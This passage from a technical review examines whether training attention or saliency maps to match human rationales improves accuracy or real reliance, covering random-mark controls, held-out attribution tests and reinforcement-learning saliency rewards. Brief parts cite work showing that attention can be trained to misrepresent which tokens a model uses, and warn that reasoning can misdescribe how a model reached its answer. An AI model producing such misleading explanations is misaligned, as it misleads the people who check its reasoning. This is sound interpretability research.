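Each of the k relevant tokens gets a target dᵢ of 1/k, and every other token gets 0. The loss compares these targets with the attention from BERT's classification token in the last layer:

attention loss = (λ/H) Σₕ Σᵢ (αₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

where H is the number of trained heads. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a full stop and 0.1 on each of the four relevant words, its share of the sum is 0.36 + 4 × 0.0225 = 0.45. Unlike the cross-entropy loss above, this one can reach zero. Stacey and colleagues first trained each of the 12 heads separately to see which benefited most, and got the best results by training the top three and leaving the others free.

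The next table gives average accuracy over 25 random seeds. The hard subset contains pairs that a model reading only the hypothesis gets wrong. MultiNLI has sentence pairs from other kinds of text, and HANS has pairs on which simple rules about sentence structure fail. People wrote the ANLI pairs to fool models.

| Stacey and colleagues | Ordinary BERT | With human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI test pairs | 89.77 | 90.17 |
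| Hard subset | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 |

The gains are small, but all except the one on ANLI are statistically significant, and most are larger on unfamiliar or difficult pairs. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, accuracy on the ordinary test pairs rose only from 92.59% to 92.69%.

Kamp and colleagues found no change for BERT on the same data set, but the two results are compatible. A gain of 0.4 points on 89.77 is a relative improvement of about 0.4%, well inside their confidence interval of a 0.5% fall to a 1.2% rise. Three runs are too few to detect an effect of that size.

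Ordinary BERT attended most often to the full stop. When Stacey and colleagues trained all 12 heads, the share of attention on the premise and the marker after it rose from 23% to 51%. Models for this task are known to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, so the increased attention to the premise could explain why performance improved more on the hard subset.

### Closer agreement with annotators

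Other researchers want the heat map itself to look right, for example so that a moderator can see why a program flagged a post. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, 2025) trained one attention head in BERT's middle layers with a squared-error loss on posts that annotators had labeled offensive or hateful. The trained model's accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary BERT.

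A score that counts how often the highlighted words overlap substantially with the human rationale rose from 0.130 to 0.539. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how attention ranks all the words, fell slightly, from 0.778 to 0.753. The loss apparently made it easier to separate highlighted words from the rest at a fixed threshold without improving the ranking. Among the faithfulness measures, sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, but comprehensiveness got a little worse, from 0.447 to 0.417.

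*X-MuTeST* (2026) trains hate speech classifiers in English, Hindi and Telugu in two stages, first on human rationales and then on targets that its own explanation method computes. Its "attention" is a softmax over the dot products between each word's final vector and the classification token's final vector, not the weights that the transformer's heads compute. A low loss on this attention means that the marked words have vectors similar to the classification token's, but it doesn't measure how any head distributed its weights.

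### Outlines of objects in images

In vision research, "attention" often means a class activation map, which is a saliency map and not a set of attention weights. The map is a sum of the feature maps from a late layer of the network, each weighted by how much it supports a given class. Grad-CAM, one version of this method, gets those weights from gradients. Networks without an attention mechanism can also produce such maps.

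Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, train the Grad-CAM map to fill a segmentation mask, an outline of the object that usually comes from a person or has a person's approval. The map has values between 0 and 1, and the loss is

mask loss = mean value outside the outline − mean value inside it

A map that averages 0.5 outside the outline and 0.2 inside it has a loss of 0.3, while one that exactly fills the outline has a loss of −1. The loss is therefore lowest when the map covers the whole object, even if the classifier needs only part of it, such as a cat's face. Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether a classifier should attend to the whole object.

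The experiments covered six networks, including three with transformer layers, on breast ultrasound scans, pet breeds and flowers. The overlap between map and outline rose sharply, for instance from 10.8% to 67.2% for a ResNet on pets. Accuracy was higher in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and data set, by 0.1 to 12 points.

To measure faithfulness, they blanked out pixels in the order of the map, most important first, and tracked the network's confidence. The area under the confidence curve was 13.6% smaller than for ordinary networks, where smaller is better. When they started from a blank image and restored the pixels in the same order, a larger area was better, and it increased by 6.4%. The paper's headline improvement of over 35% comes from a comparison with networks whose target regions came from CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

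That comparison also casts doubt on the explanation for the higher accuracy. The maps of the CLIP-guided networks overlapped the object by only 2% to 13%, yet these networks were about as accurate as those trained on outlines, which were more accurate in 9 of the 18 combinations. On the ultrasound scans, a vision transformer scored 70.3% without guidance and 82.3% with outlines. In a separate set of runs, it scored 83.6% with outlines and 82.6% with CLIP's regions. If a target that mostly misses the tumour helps as much as one that covers it, the benefit may come from adding an extra loss, whatever its target.

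*Learning to Look*, which also trains a class activation map, used data with deliberate shortcuts. In one set of handwritten digits, each digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are reversed in the test. An ordinary network scored 0.1%, and the network with a trained map scored 64.9%. In the other set, a grey patch at the edge of the image reveals the digit in training. Training the map raised accuracy on this set from 52.8% to 96.2%, close to the 97% to 99% of three methods that rely on human annotation.

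Although the target maps came from a vision-language model, people still supplied the knowledge of the shortcuts. For the patches, the model's text prompts listed "corner patch" as background. For the colours, the researchers reduced each target to a band around the digit's edge, to favour shape over colour. The accuracy gains are large enough to show that the networks no longer relied only on the shortcuts. The paper gives no faithfulness scores for the maps.

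### Random marks that worked as well as human ones

Training on meaningless saliency maps can test whether any extra loss would help. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) did this for visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. The paper examined two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR. Both supervise the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to each region of the picture, so again neither supervises attention weights. HINT trains the model to rank the regions by importance as people do. SCR penalises the model when an unimportant region influences the right answer more than an important one, or when the most influential region supports a wrong answer more strongly than the right one.

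Shrestha and colleagues' main data set, VQA-CP, has different common answers in training and test, which lowers the accuracy of models that guess from the question alone. They trained both methods with human marks, with the human scores inverted so that irrelevant regions counted as important, and with random scores that changed on every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the last column for VQAv2, whose common answers are the same in training and test.

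| Shrestha and colleagues | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human marks | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted marks | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random marks | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human marks | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, inverted marks | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random marks | 69.6 | 49.2 | 61.5 |
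| Penalty on all answers | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

Training on human marks raised scores on the VQA-CP test by eight or nine points, and so did training on inverted or random marks. The differences between kinds of marks were not statistically significant. Models trained on different marks were also right or wrong on the same questions about 90% of the time.

Shrestha and colleagues explain the gain as regularisation, meaning that the extra loss keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. Suppose the answer is "no" for 70% of the yes-or-no questions in training but only 30% in the test. A model that always answers "no" scores 70% in training and 30% in the test, while one that guesses at random scores about 50% on both. Anything that disrupts the habit of answering "no" can therefore lower training accuracy by 20 points and raise test accuracy by 20, without the model making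 any better use of the picture.

The results fit this account well. Training accuracy fell with every variant, and so did accuracy on VQAv2, where the answer habits learned in training still help. In VQA-CP, "no" is the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test. The unguided model got 41.1% of the yes-or-no questions right, worse than tossing a coin. HINT with human marks raised this to 65.2%. SCR raised it to 70.3% with human marks and 74.7% with random marks. On questions with open answers, HINT gained 0.3 points and SCR 0.8.

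The last row of the table reports the most direct test of the explanation. Shrestha and colleagues removed the marks and added a loss that pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training questions produced the same gain as the human marks.

Human marks did improve the model's gradient maps slightly, but the accuracy gain came from something else. With HINT, the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and people's scores rose from 0.01 to 0.10, while random marks raised it to 0.06. The most influential region was among the three most relevant ones in only 30% of the HINT model's correct answers.

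### Later random controls

The finding does not hold for every kind of human guidance. The next table compares later controls, again by accuracy in percent. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) tested visual question answering with changed answer frequencies, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused the method of Eilertsen and colleagues for hate speech.

| Study and test | No guidance | Human marks | Random or shuffled marks |
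|---|---|---|---|
| Stacey and colleagues, e-SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | 89.50 |
| Stacey and colleagues, hard subset | 79.36 | 80.15 | 78.84 |
| Ying and colleagues, artificial scenes | 36.80 | 43.78 | 33.28 |
| Ying and colleagues, photographs (GQA) | 31.80 | 34.88 | 29.93 |
| Muscato and colleagues, English | – | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Muscato and colleagues, Portuguese | – | 90.4 | 90.4 |

Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets within the premise and within the hypothesis separately. The shuffled targets sent the same total attention to the premise as the human ones, but accuracy fell below that of ordinary BERT. So neither general regularisation nor the push towards the premise is enough to explain their gain. The annotators' exact choices still may not have mattered. Human explanations favour nouns and verbs, and shuffling moves some of the attention to words like "the", so a rule that favoured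 nouns and verbs might have worked too.

Ying and colleagues combined four losses that train the model to answer correctly when given only the marked objects, to give an uncertain answer when given only the unmarked ones, to have small gradients for unmarked objects, and to match its gradients to the human scores. With random marks, the first two losses train the model to answer from the wrong objects, so the drop in accuracy below the unguided baseline is unsurprising. The gain over that baseline with human marks is stronger evidence that human guidance helps.

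However, some of the benefit did not depend on the human marks. On the artificial scenes, training the model to answer from only the marked objects raised accuracy from 36.80% to 40.91%, but training it to answer from random subsets of objects raised it to 39.08%. The full method gave the best accuracy, but it lowered the rank correlation between the model's saliency maps and the human marks from 0.29 to 0.23. HINT and SCR barely beat the unguided model on the artificial scenes and did slightly worse than it on a photograph data set scored only on open questions. This fits the finding that their gains came from yes-or-no questions.

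The hate speech control is weaker. Muscato and colleagues trained with a single random seed. In English, random tokens gave lower accuracy than human rationales, but the figure for human rationales matches the five-seed average that Eilertsen and colleagues had published. In Portuguese, random tokens made no difference to accuracy, though attention overlapped much less with the human rationales.

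Kamp and colleagues did not train on random rationales as a control, and *Learning to Look* did not train on random maps. The closest equivalent in CAMAL's experiments is its comparison with CLIP. Without such a control, a gain in accuracy may be due to regularisation, particularly when the test data differ from the training data, as in argument detection on new topics.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, offer another reason human marks may have seemed useless. Visual question answering models usually receive a list of detected objects instead of the picture, and the detector often misses or misidentifies the object the question is about. Only 30% of their training questions came with all the relevant information. For the rest, the loss trained the model to attend to something that did not contain the answer.

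Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and tested a loss on actual attention weights. Ying and colleagues had dropped that kind of loss after early experiments suggested it was ineffective. On test questions with complete information and changed answer frequencies, the loss raised accuracy from 62.5% to 66.2%. With the original, flawed object lists, it had lowered accuracy from 55.9% to 55.3%. Reich and Schultz did not report a random control either, but accuracy also rose from 78.8% to 80.1% on complete questions whose answer frequencies had not changed, and a model would not gain accuracy there just by relying less on the old answer frequencies. On a second data set, with less precise marks and questions that often require common sense, they found no consistent benefit.

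## Does the model rely on the tokens its attention points to?

A saliency map from a method that played no part in training can help check whether a model uses the words that people marked. If the model has come to rely more on those words, this held-out map should move towards them too. This is a better check than a gain in accuracy or a better score for the map that the loss trained, neither of which can show whether the model uses the marked words. Ferreira and colleagues ran the most direct test with a held-out map.

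### The held-out attribution test

They fine-tuned BigBird-RoBERTa, a transformer encoder that can process long texts, to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The 6,920 training sentences came from SST, a data set in which people labelled the sentiment of every phrase as well as every sentence. They used a heuristic to turn these labels into rationales. The auxiliary loss was the mean absolute difference between a map and the rationale. They trained each version of the model with 15 random seeds.

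The loss guided one of three maps: top-layer attention from the classification token, attention rollout, or input times gradient. The maps it didn't guide served as held-out checks, along with two methods that need more computation, ALTI and DecompX. ALTI measures how much each token's vector contributes to the attention block's output in each layer, then combines the layers much as rollout does. DecompX splits every vector into parts, one per input token, and tracks the parts through the whole encoder, including the feed-forward networks. It can also track them through the classification head, which turns the classification token's vector into a decision.

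The table shows how well each map agreed with the rationales. The measure is AUC, the percent chance that a randomly chosen marked token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random scores would get 50.

| Guided map | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
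| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

Guiding attention raised its agreement with the rationales from 35.6 to 78.6, but agreement for DecompX (with the head) hardly changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. Agreement for rollout and input times gradient did not change either. Ferreira and colleagues also compared the maps token by token and found that, for each held-out method, maps from a guided and an ordinary model were about as similar as maps from two ordinary models with different seeds.

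ALTI is the exception, rising 5.5 points. But ALTI's calculation includes the top-layer attention weights, so the score can rise just because those weights changed. In a network trained on the attention loss alone, with no sentiment labels, ALTI reached 78.2 while DecompX fell to 53.0. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the sentiment decision came to depend more on the marked words.

### How lower layers can keep the old computation

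Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement layer by layer and found that guided attention had changed it only in the top layer. The layers below have already combined information from different words, and the classification token's own vector may contain most of what the decision needs. The residual connection carries that vector past the top layer's attention, whatever the attention weights are.

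Suppose a two-layer network has learned that sequels get bad reviews, and a person has marked "tedious" in the phrase "a tedious sequel". In the first layer, the classification token attends only to "sequel", while the position of "tedious" gives 0.8 of its attention to "sequel" and 0.2 to itself. In the top layer, the classification token attends only to "tedious", so the attention loss is zero. But information from "sequel" still reaches the top layer through both the classification token's own vector and the vector at "tedious".

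Rollout detects this, giving "sequel" 0.45, "tedious" 0.30 and the classification token 0.25. A loss on the rollout map would therefore still be high, and training could lower it only by also changing attention in the first layer.

Top-layer attention is a local attribution, since it describes how one layer combines the vectors it receives. Rollout, input times gradient, ALTI and DecompX are global attributions, which trace the output back to the input tokens. A loss on a local map sends some gradient to the lower layers, because their vectors determine the top layer's queries and keys. But it doesn't require the lower layers to take their information from the marked words.

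However, the table shows that adding a loss on a global map didn't work either. When rollout was the guided map, its own score rose only from 27.9 to 28.7. Ferreira and colleagues chose λ from 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 by the lowest sentiment loss, a criterion that favours settings that leave the explanation loss high. When they tried values of λ up to 100, the explanation loss fell towards its minimum, but the sentiment loss rose, more with rollout than with attention.

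### Training under a bound

To force the issue, Ferreira and colleagues set a limit on the explanation loss in advance:

minimise the sentiment loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

In their work on sparse attention, Draye and colleagues did the reverse, limiting the prediction loss and minimising the auxiliary one. Here, the bound b came from networks trained on the explanation loss alone, so it was close to the lowest value training could reach. For rollout, that lowest value was 0.032. The ordinary loss with a fixed λ left the explanation loss at 0.064, and bounded training reduced it to 0.033.

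Bounding the loss on top-layer attention raised that map's agreement further, to 87.6, but did not raise DecompX's. Bounding the rollout loss raised agreement for every map: rollout to 89.1, input times gradient to 67.6, DecompX from 57.5 to 81.3, and DecompX with the head from 58.5 to 76.9. Bounding the loss on input times gradient raised DecompX less, to 64.8, or 61.3 with the head. So an explanation loss can change what a model relies on if it covers the whole network and training enforces it.

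The next table shows these changes alongside the F1 scores. All models were trained on SST, and the last four columns show results on other collections of reviews.

| Guided map | DecompX agreement | SST test | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 94.36 | 91.01 | 94.41 | 91.20 | 83.89 |
| Attention, fixed λ | 57.8 | 94.33 | 93.10 | 95.09 | 91.87 | 84.10 |
| Rollout, fixed λ | 57.4 | 94.09 | 92.72 | 94.77 | 91.88 | 84.15 |
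| Input × gradient, fixed λ | 57.6 | 94.13 | 91.11 | 94.72 | 91.30 | 84.29 |
| Attention, bounded | 56.8 | 94.45 | 90.59 | 94.52 | 90.65 | 83.38 |
| Rollout, bounded | 81.3 | 91.11 | 89.56 | 92.40 | 89.19 | 81.44 |
| Input × gradient, bounded | 64.8 | 91.59 | 75.80 | 88.99 | 83.35 | 79.95 |

Guiding attention with a fixed λ raised F1 on all four unfamiliar collections, most of all on Movies, from 91.01 to 93.10. The gain can't be credited to greater reliance on the words people marked as relevant, which is the usual explanation for such gains. DecompX had not changed on SST, and it needs too much memory for the long reviews in Movies. Input times gradient, which is also held out here, stayed at 58.1 on Movies. Guiding rollout with a fixed λ gave nearly the same gain on Movies, although no map changed much, not even the guided one.

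The gain is also uncertain, at about 1.6 times its standard error. Much of the difference in the averages is because fewer guided models than ordinary ones did badly on Movies.

The two versions that clearly changed the model's reliance lowered F1 on every collection. With bounded rollout, F1 on the SST test fell by 3.25 points, far more than it varied between seeds. With input times gradient, F1 on Movies fell to 75.80, but the standard deviation was 15.1, so this fall is less typical than it looks. This method was also unstable to train. Only about one seed in three reached both a low sentiment loss and a low explanation loss, so Ferreira and colleagues had to train extra models to get 15 usable ones.

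Relying on the right words made the classifier worse, perhaps because the rationales leave out useful evidence or because the bound is too strict. Rollout also penalises a marked word's position for taking in information from unmarked words, even when those words change its meaning. Bounded training on random tokens would show whether this restriction or the choice of words lowered accuracy, but the paper has no such control.

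It also found no level of agreement that predicts good performance. Across individual models, neither F1 on SST nor agreement with the rationales correlated with F1 on Movies. A developer who trained 15 models and kept the one whose map best matched the rationales would have no reason to expect it to do best on new reviews.

### How far the result extends

The experiment covers one task, sentiment classification, and one pretrained model. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently. But sentiment classification is likely to reveal little, because many words in a review may indicate the same sentiment and a model can switch between them without losing accuracy.

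Evidence from the held-out maps is more limited for unfamiliar text because it comes from only 50 short Yelp reviews, with rationales that a language model drafted and the researchers corrected. Guiding attention with a fixed λ raised attention's agreement with the rationales from 51.9 to 69.7, but DecompX's agreement fell from 60.3 to 59.3. Bounded rollout raised DecompX's agreement to 67.9, a much smaller change than on SST. Part of the new reliance may not have carried over to the Yelp reviews.

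The test also assumes that the held-out methods are right. Ferreira and colleagues found DecompX and ALTI to be the most faithful of the methods by deleting highly ranked tokens, but they ran this check only on the ordinary model.

### A replication with SHAP

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeated the held-out test in *BERT, are you paying attention?* with two other models, BERT and DeBERTa, on three tasks: sentiment, hate speech, and whether a comment supports or opposes a given topic. They tried five loss functions and tuned λ separately for each. Their held-out method was SHAP, which hides words in many combinations and averages each word's effect on the output.

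On SST, with all the training data, the AUC for BERT's attention rose from 0.49 to as much as 0.83, while the AUC for SHAP fell from 0.64 to about 0.61. For DeBERTa, attention's AUC rose from 0.53 to as much as 0.74, while SHAP's fell from 0.57 to 0.56. Across the experiments, agreement for attention and for SHAP did not rise together.

SHAP did change a lot on hate speech, where training DeBERTa's attention to match human rationales raised SHAP's agreement with those rationales from 0.57 to 0.75. But training attention to match random tokens, chosen from outside the rationales where possible, raised it to 0.74. Both kinds of training raised F1 from 0.68 to 0.73. The higher accuracy probably explains the rise in agreement, because SHAP tended to agree better with people on more accurate models, whatever had made them more accurate.

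Random tokens also often gave similar gains in F1. With 200 film reviews for training and a KL divergence loss, BERT scored 0.48 without guidance, 0.75 with human rationales and 0.74 with random tokens. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the attention loss works mainly as noise that prevents overfitting. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that a model could lower its training loss only by memorising the texts. Ordinary BERT began memorising them after about 100 steps, but the guided models did not, and the curves for human and random tokens looked alike. This result is consistent with their explanation but does not establish it, because anything that slows learning could have the same effect.

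### When the alternative is a planted shortcut

The same study has the best evidence that guiding attention can change which tokens a model relies on. In a share of 500 training reviews, Herrewijnen and colleagues ended the sentences of positive reviews with exclamation marks and those of negative reviews with question marks. They then tested the models on unaltered reviews and on reviews with this rule reversed. A model that follows the punctuation should get every reversed review wrong. The table gives BERT's F1 with a squared-error attention loss, averaged over three seeds.

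| Training reviews altered | Reversed: no guidance | Reversed: human | Reversed: random | Unaltered: no guidance | Unaltered: human | Unaltered: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

With 75% of the reviews altered, human rationales raised the score on unaltered text from 0.55 to 0.83, while random tokens had almost no effect. The random tokens never included the planted punctuation either, so training the model to ignore it can't explain why the human rationales did better. The guided model must have learned more from the words, but it still followed the punctuation almost every time on reversed reviews, so it hadn't learned to prefer the words.

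DeBERTa was less prone to the shortcut, and its results were more erratic. With 25% of the reviews altered, it scored 0.51 on reversed reviews without guidance. When guided with an absolute-error loss, it scored 0.73 with human rationales and 0.52 with random tokens. With a loss that only requires marked tokens to rank above unmarked ones, it scored 0.71 with human rationales and 0.74 with random tokens. The standard deviations of these scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.34.

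SHAP did not detect the change. In the 75% case, BERT's SHAP agreement with the rationales was 0.54 without guidance and 0.55 with it, although its F1 on unaltered reviews rose by 28 points. An unchanged held-out map therefore doesn't prove that reliance is unchanged. This weakens the negative results somewhat, though those of Ferreira and colleagues don't depend on any single method.

### Penalising gradients on a known shortcut

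Losses on gradients can have larger effects. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, start from an older method that penalises the gradient on every feature that someone has marked as irrelevant:

penalty = λ ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖²

where m is 1 for an irrelevant feature and 0 for a relevant one, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The penalty looks only at the gradient for the exact training input. Suppose a model's output stays at 0 while a shortcut feature is below 0.4, climbs to 1 as the feature reaches 0.6, and is flat from there on. If the feature is always 0 or 1 in training, the gradient is zero for every training input and so is the penalty, although switching the feature from 0 to 1 reverses the output. Their remedy penalises the largest gradient within a set distance of each input. A distance of 0.5 would reach the slope in this example.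 Because finding the true maximum is intractable for large networks, they approximate it, for instance by random sampling or by a gradient-based search.

On film reviews with a planted shortcut, accuracy in the group of reviews where each model did worst was 0.1% without guidance, 64.7% with the older penalty and 83.0% with the search-based version. The last two figures have standard deviations of about 20 and 12 points, but a rise from nearly zero is too large to be chance. On photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain a giveaway such as a coloured patch, the older penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered the average over groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. Random sampling raised worst-group accuracy to 78.2% and the average to 87.3%.

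So greater reliance on the right features doesn't always reduce accuracy. Ghitu and colleagues remove one feature known to mislead and test on data where it does. Bounded training in the sentiment experiment instead pushed the model towards a few marked words and away from everything else, including good evidence.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) applied held-out methods to image classifiers, using handwritten digits in which a grey square in the corner reveals the label in training but not in the test. It reports the share of each saliency map that fell on the square before and after training with the older gradient penalty. The share for integrated gradients, which the paper counts as the guided method, fell from 23.1% to 0.0%. It also fell for the held-out methods, from 38.7% to 13.3% for Grad-CAM and from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME. Test accuracy rose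 from 78.9% to 98.8%. With arbitrary marks in place of the square, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points.

Here the held-out maps and the accuracy both indicate that the classifier came to rely less on the square, but the guided map alone would have suggested that the square no longer mattered at all. When the penalty acted on Grad-CAM instead, the pattern reversed, with 1.5% of the Grad-CAM map on the square and 11.9% of the integrated gradients map. It is hard to say how much of the shortcut remains, because the methods give different results and any of them may be wrong.

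### Testing by intervention

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that attention can be trained to misrepresent which tokens a model uses. A tidy attention map after training is therefore not evidence that the model relies on the tokens it highlights, even when nobody intended to mislead.

Eilertsen and colleagues describe the explanations from their guided hate speech classifier as more faithful, although its comprehensiveness fell slightly. Comprehensiveness measures how much the classifier's confidence drops when the words highlighted by attention are removed, so it should have risen if the classifier had come to depend more on those words.

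*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a 2026 review, concludes that attention weights are insufficient evidence of causal importance and that researchers need to change the model's components and observe the effect. The review is about ordinary models, but the same reasoning applies to guided ones. A direct test would take models trained with human marks, with random marks and without guidance, replace marked and unmarked words in turn, and compare how much the predictions change. The reversed punctuation experiment is close to this test because it alters the input and records what the model does.

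*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) shows that attention and causal effect can differ widely when no auxiliary loss guides attention. Its transformer reads a sequence of numbers indexed by position. To measure how much each position mattered, the researchers replaced the network's internal activity with its activity on other inputs. Position 31 had the largest effect but received less than 1% of the attention in the head they examined. Position 11 was among the two that received the most attention across the layers, but its effect was not among the ten largest. Attention did favour prime-numbered positions, the kind that mattered, but not the specific primes that mattered most.

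## Can saliency be rewarded in reinforcement learning?

An auxiliary loss needs a gradient that measures how a small change in each parameter would alter the attention, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a score for each response. The model writes several responses, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The score can therefore come from a saliency map that would take a lot of compute to differentiate or can't be differentiated at all. But the reward doesn't push the attention weights directly towards a target, so the score can rise because the model attends differently or because it writes something different.

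Most of the recent work uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from 2024. The model, called the policy, writes a group of responses to the same question, often eight. Each response i receives a reward rᵢ, and its advantage compares that reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, on any one batch.

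Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer plus a saliency score between 0 and 1. Two right answers score 1.6 and 1.2, and two wrong ones score 0.4 each. The advantages are about 1.35, 0.58, −0.96 and −0.96, so correctness matters most. But if all four answers are right and their saliency scores are 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the advantages are about 1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. On questions that the model always gets right, the update depends only on saliency, and training makes one of the right answers less likely.

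### Reasoning that the answer depends on

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they may not use it to reach the answer. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) rewards reasoning that affects the answer. It builds on AtMan, a 2023 attribution method that suppresses attention to one token at a time and records how the output changes. Its version learns how much attention each token needs.

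For every response, the program first suppresses attention to all the reasoning tokens, but not to the question or the answer. It does this by adding a negative number to each reasoning token's attention score before the softmax. The number starts at −0.4, and the program multiplies it by 10 before adding it, which divides the token's exponentiated score by e⁴, or about 55. If the reasoning held half of the attention at some position, it would then hold about 2%.

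The program then freezes the model and adjusts only the mask, for 200 gradient steps, to make the answer probable again. The mask's values for tokens the answer needs should move back towards zero, while the others can stay where they were. An upper limit of zero prevents the mask from giving any token extra attention. The saliency reward is the average amount of attention restored. A wrong answer also loses one point.

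The paper's formula for this reward does the opposite of what its text describes. It divides the final mask by its starting value, which gives 1 for a token that is still suppressed and 0 for a fully restored one, so the reward would fall as attention recovers. The results fit the text better. If four of ten reasoning tokens are fully restored and six stay suppressed, the average restored amount is 0.4, and deleting four of the six unneeded tokens raises it to 0.67. The reward described in the text therefore favours short reasoning, whereas the printed formula would favour filler.

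Höth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with and without the saliency reward. They tested it on 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Stop words are common words such as "the" and "of". Pass@4 normally means the share of questions the model gets right at least once in four attempts.

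| Höth and colleagues | Reasoning tokens | Stop words, % | Numbers, % | Pass@4, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, answer reward only | 186.6 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K, with saliency reward | 104.4 | 21.6 | 16.8 | 89.6 |
| MMLU, answer reward only | 240.0 | 38.5 | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| MMLU, with saliency reward | 129.5 | 37.5 | 2.9 | 78.6 |

The reasoning became almost half as long, while pass@4 hardly fell. On GSM8K, these percentages correspond to about 54 stop words per response without the saliency reward and 23 with it, while the count of numbers fell only from about 21 to 18. So the model kept most of its arithmetic and cut the words around it. On MMLU, the model wrote less, but the mix of words barely changed.

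Pass@4 is a lenient measure for multiple-choice questions. With four options, four random guesses would score about 68%, not far below the 78.5% in the table, so a fall in single-attempt accuracy could go unnoticed. The experiment also lacks a control that rewards short responses without measuring saliency. Such a control might have shortened the reasoning just as much.

Höth and colleagues measured accuracy, length and wording, and left testing faithfulness to future work. They define saliency as the measurable causal contribution of the reasoning tokens to the answer, and regard it as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model might recognise a familiar problem, recall the answer, write a calculation that leads to it and copy the last number. The answer would then depend on the written reasoning, but the reasoning would misdescribe how the model got there. They also warn that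 the reward may make a model less likely to write "Wait, let me rethink" and correct itself, since those words may contribute little to the final answer.

### Overlap with human-drawn boxes

Vision-language models answer questions about images. They divide the image into patches and process each patch as a token alongside the text. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, reward such a model when its saliency map falls inside a box that a person drew around the relevant part of the image:

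saliency reward = saliency inside the box / saliency in the whole image

The model earns another point for a right answer and another for the required format.

For each patch, their map multiplies the attention weight by the patch's transformed value and measures how much the product raises the score of the output token, then adds up the results over all heads and layers. Negative contributions count as zero. In the earlier two-token example, such a map would correctly favour the second token. The map leaves out indirect effects, such as those that pass through the feed-forward networks.

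To find which image patches affected the answer through the reasoning, the method multiplies the answer's attention to the reasoning by the reasoning's attention to the patches, as in attention rollout. The answer's direct attention to a patch does not count. The reward therefore favours responses in which visual information passes through the written reasoning.

Gong and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, on about 273,000 examples of written reasoning. They then ran GRPO on 8,080 questions with boxes. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version, averaged over nine benchmarks. One of them, SalBench, tests whether the model can find the odd one out among similar objects.

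| Gong and colleagues | Average of nine, % | SalBench, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 49.1 |
| Fine-tuning only | 66.0 | 57.1 |
| GRPO without saliency reward | 67.1 | 56.5 |
| GRPO with saliency reward only | 68.0 | 61.5 |
| All rewards, map from raw attention | 67.8 | 60.3 |
| All rewards, map from reasoning tokens only | 66.6 | 58.5 |
| All rewards, full method | 68.6 | 63.7 |

The saliency reward adds 1.5 points to the average, but more than half of that comes from SalBench. Over the other eight benchmarks, the gain is 0.8 points. The choice of map matters, since the map that covers only the reasoning tokens did slightly worse on average than no saliency reward. More surprisingly, the model trained with GRPO on the saliency reward alone was more accurate than the model rewarded for right answers.

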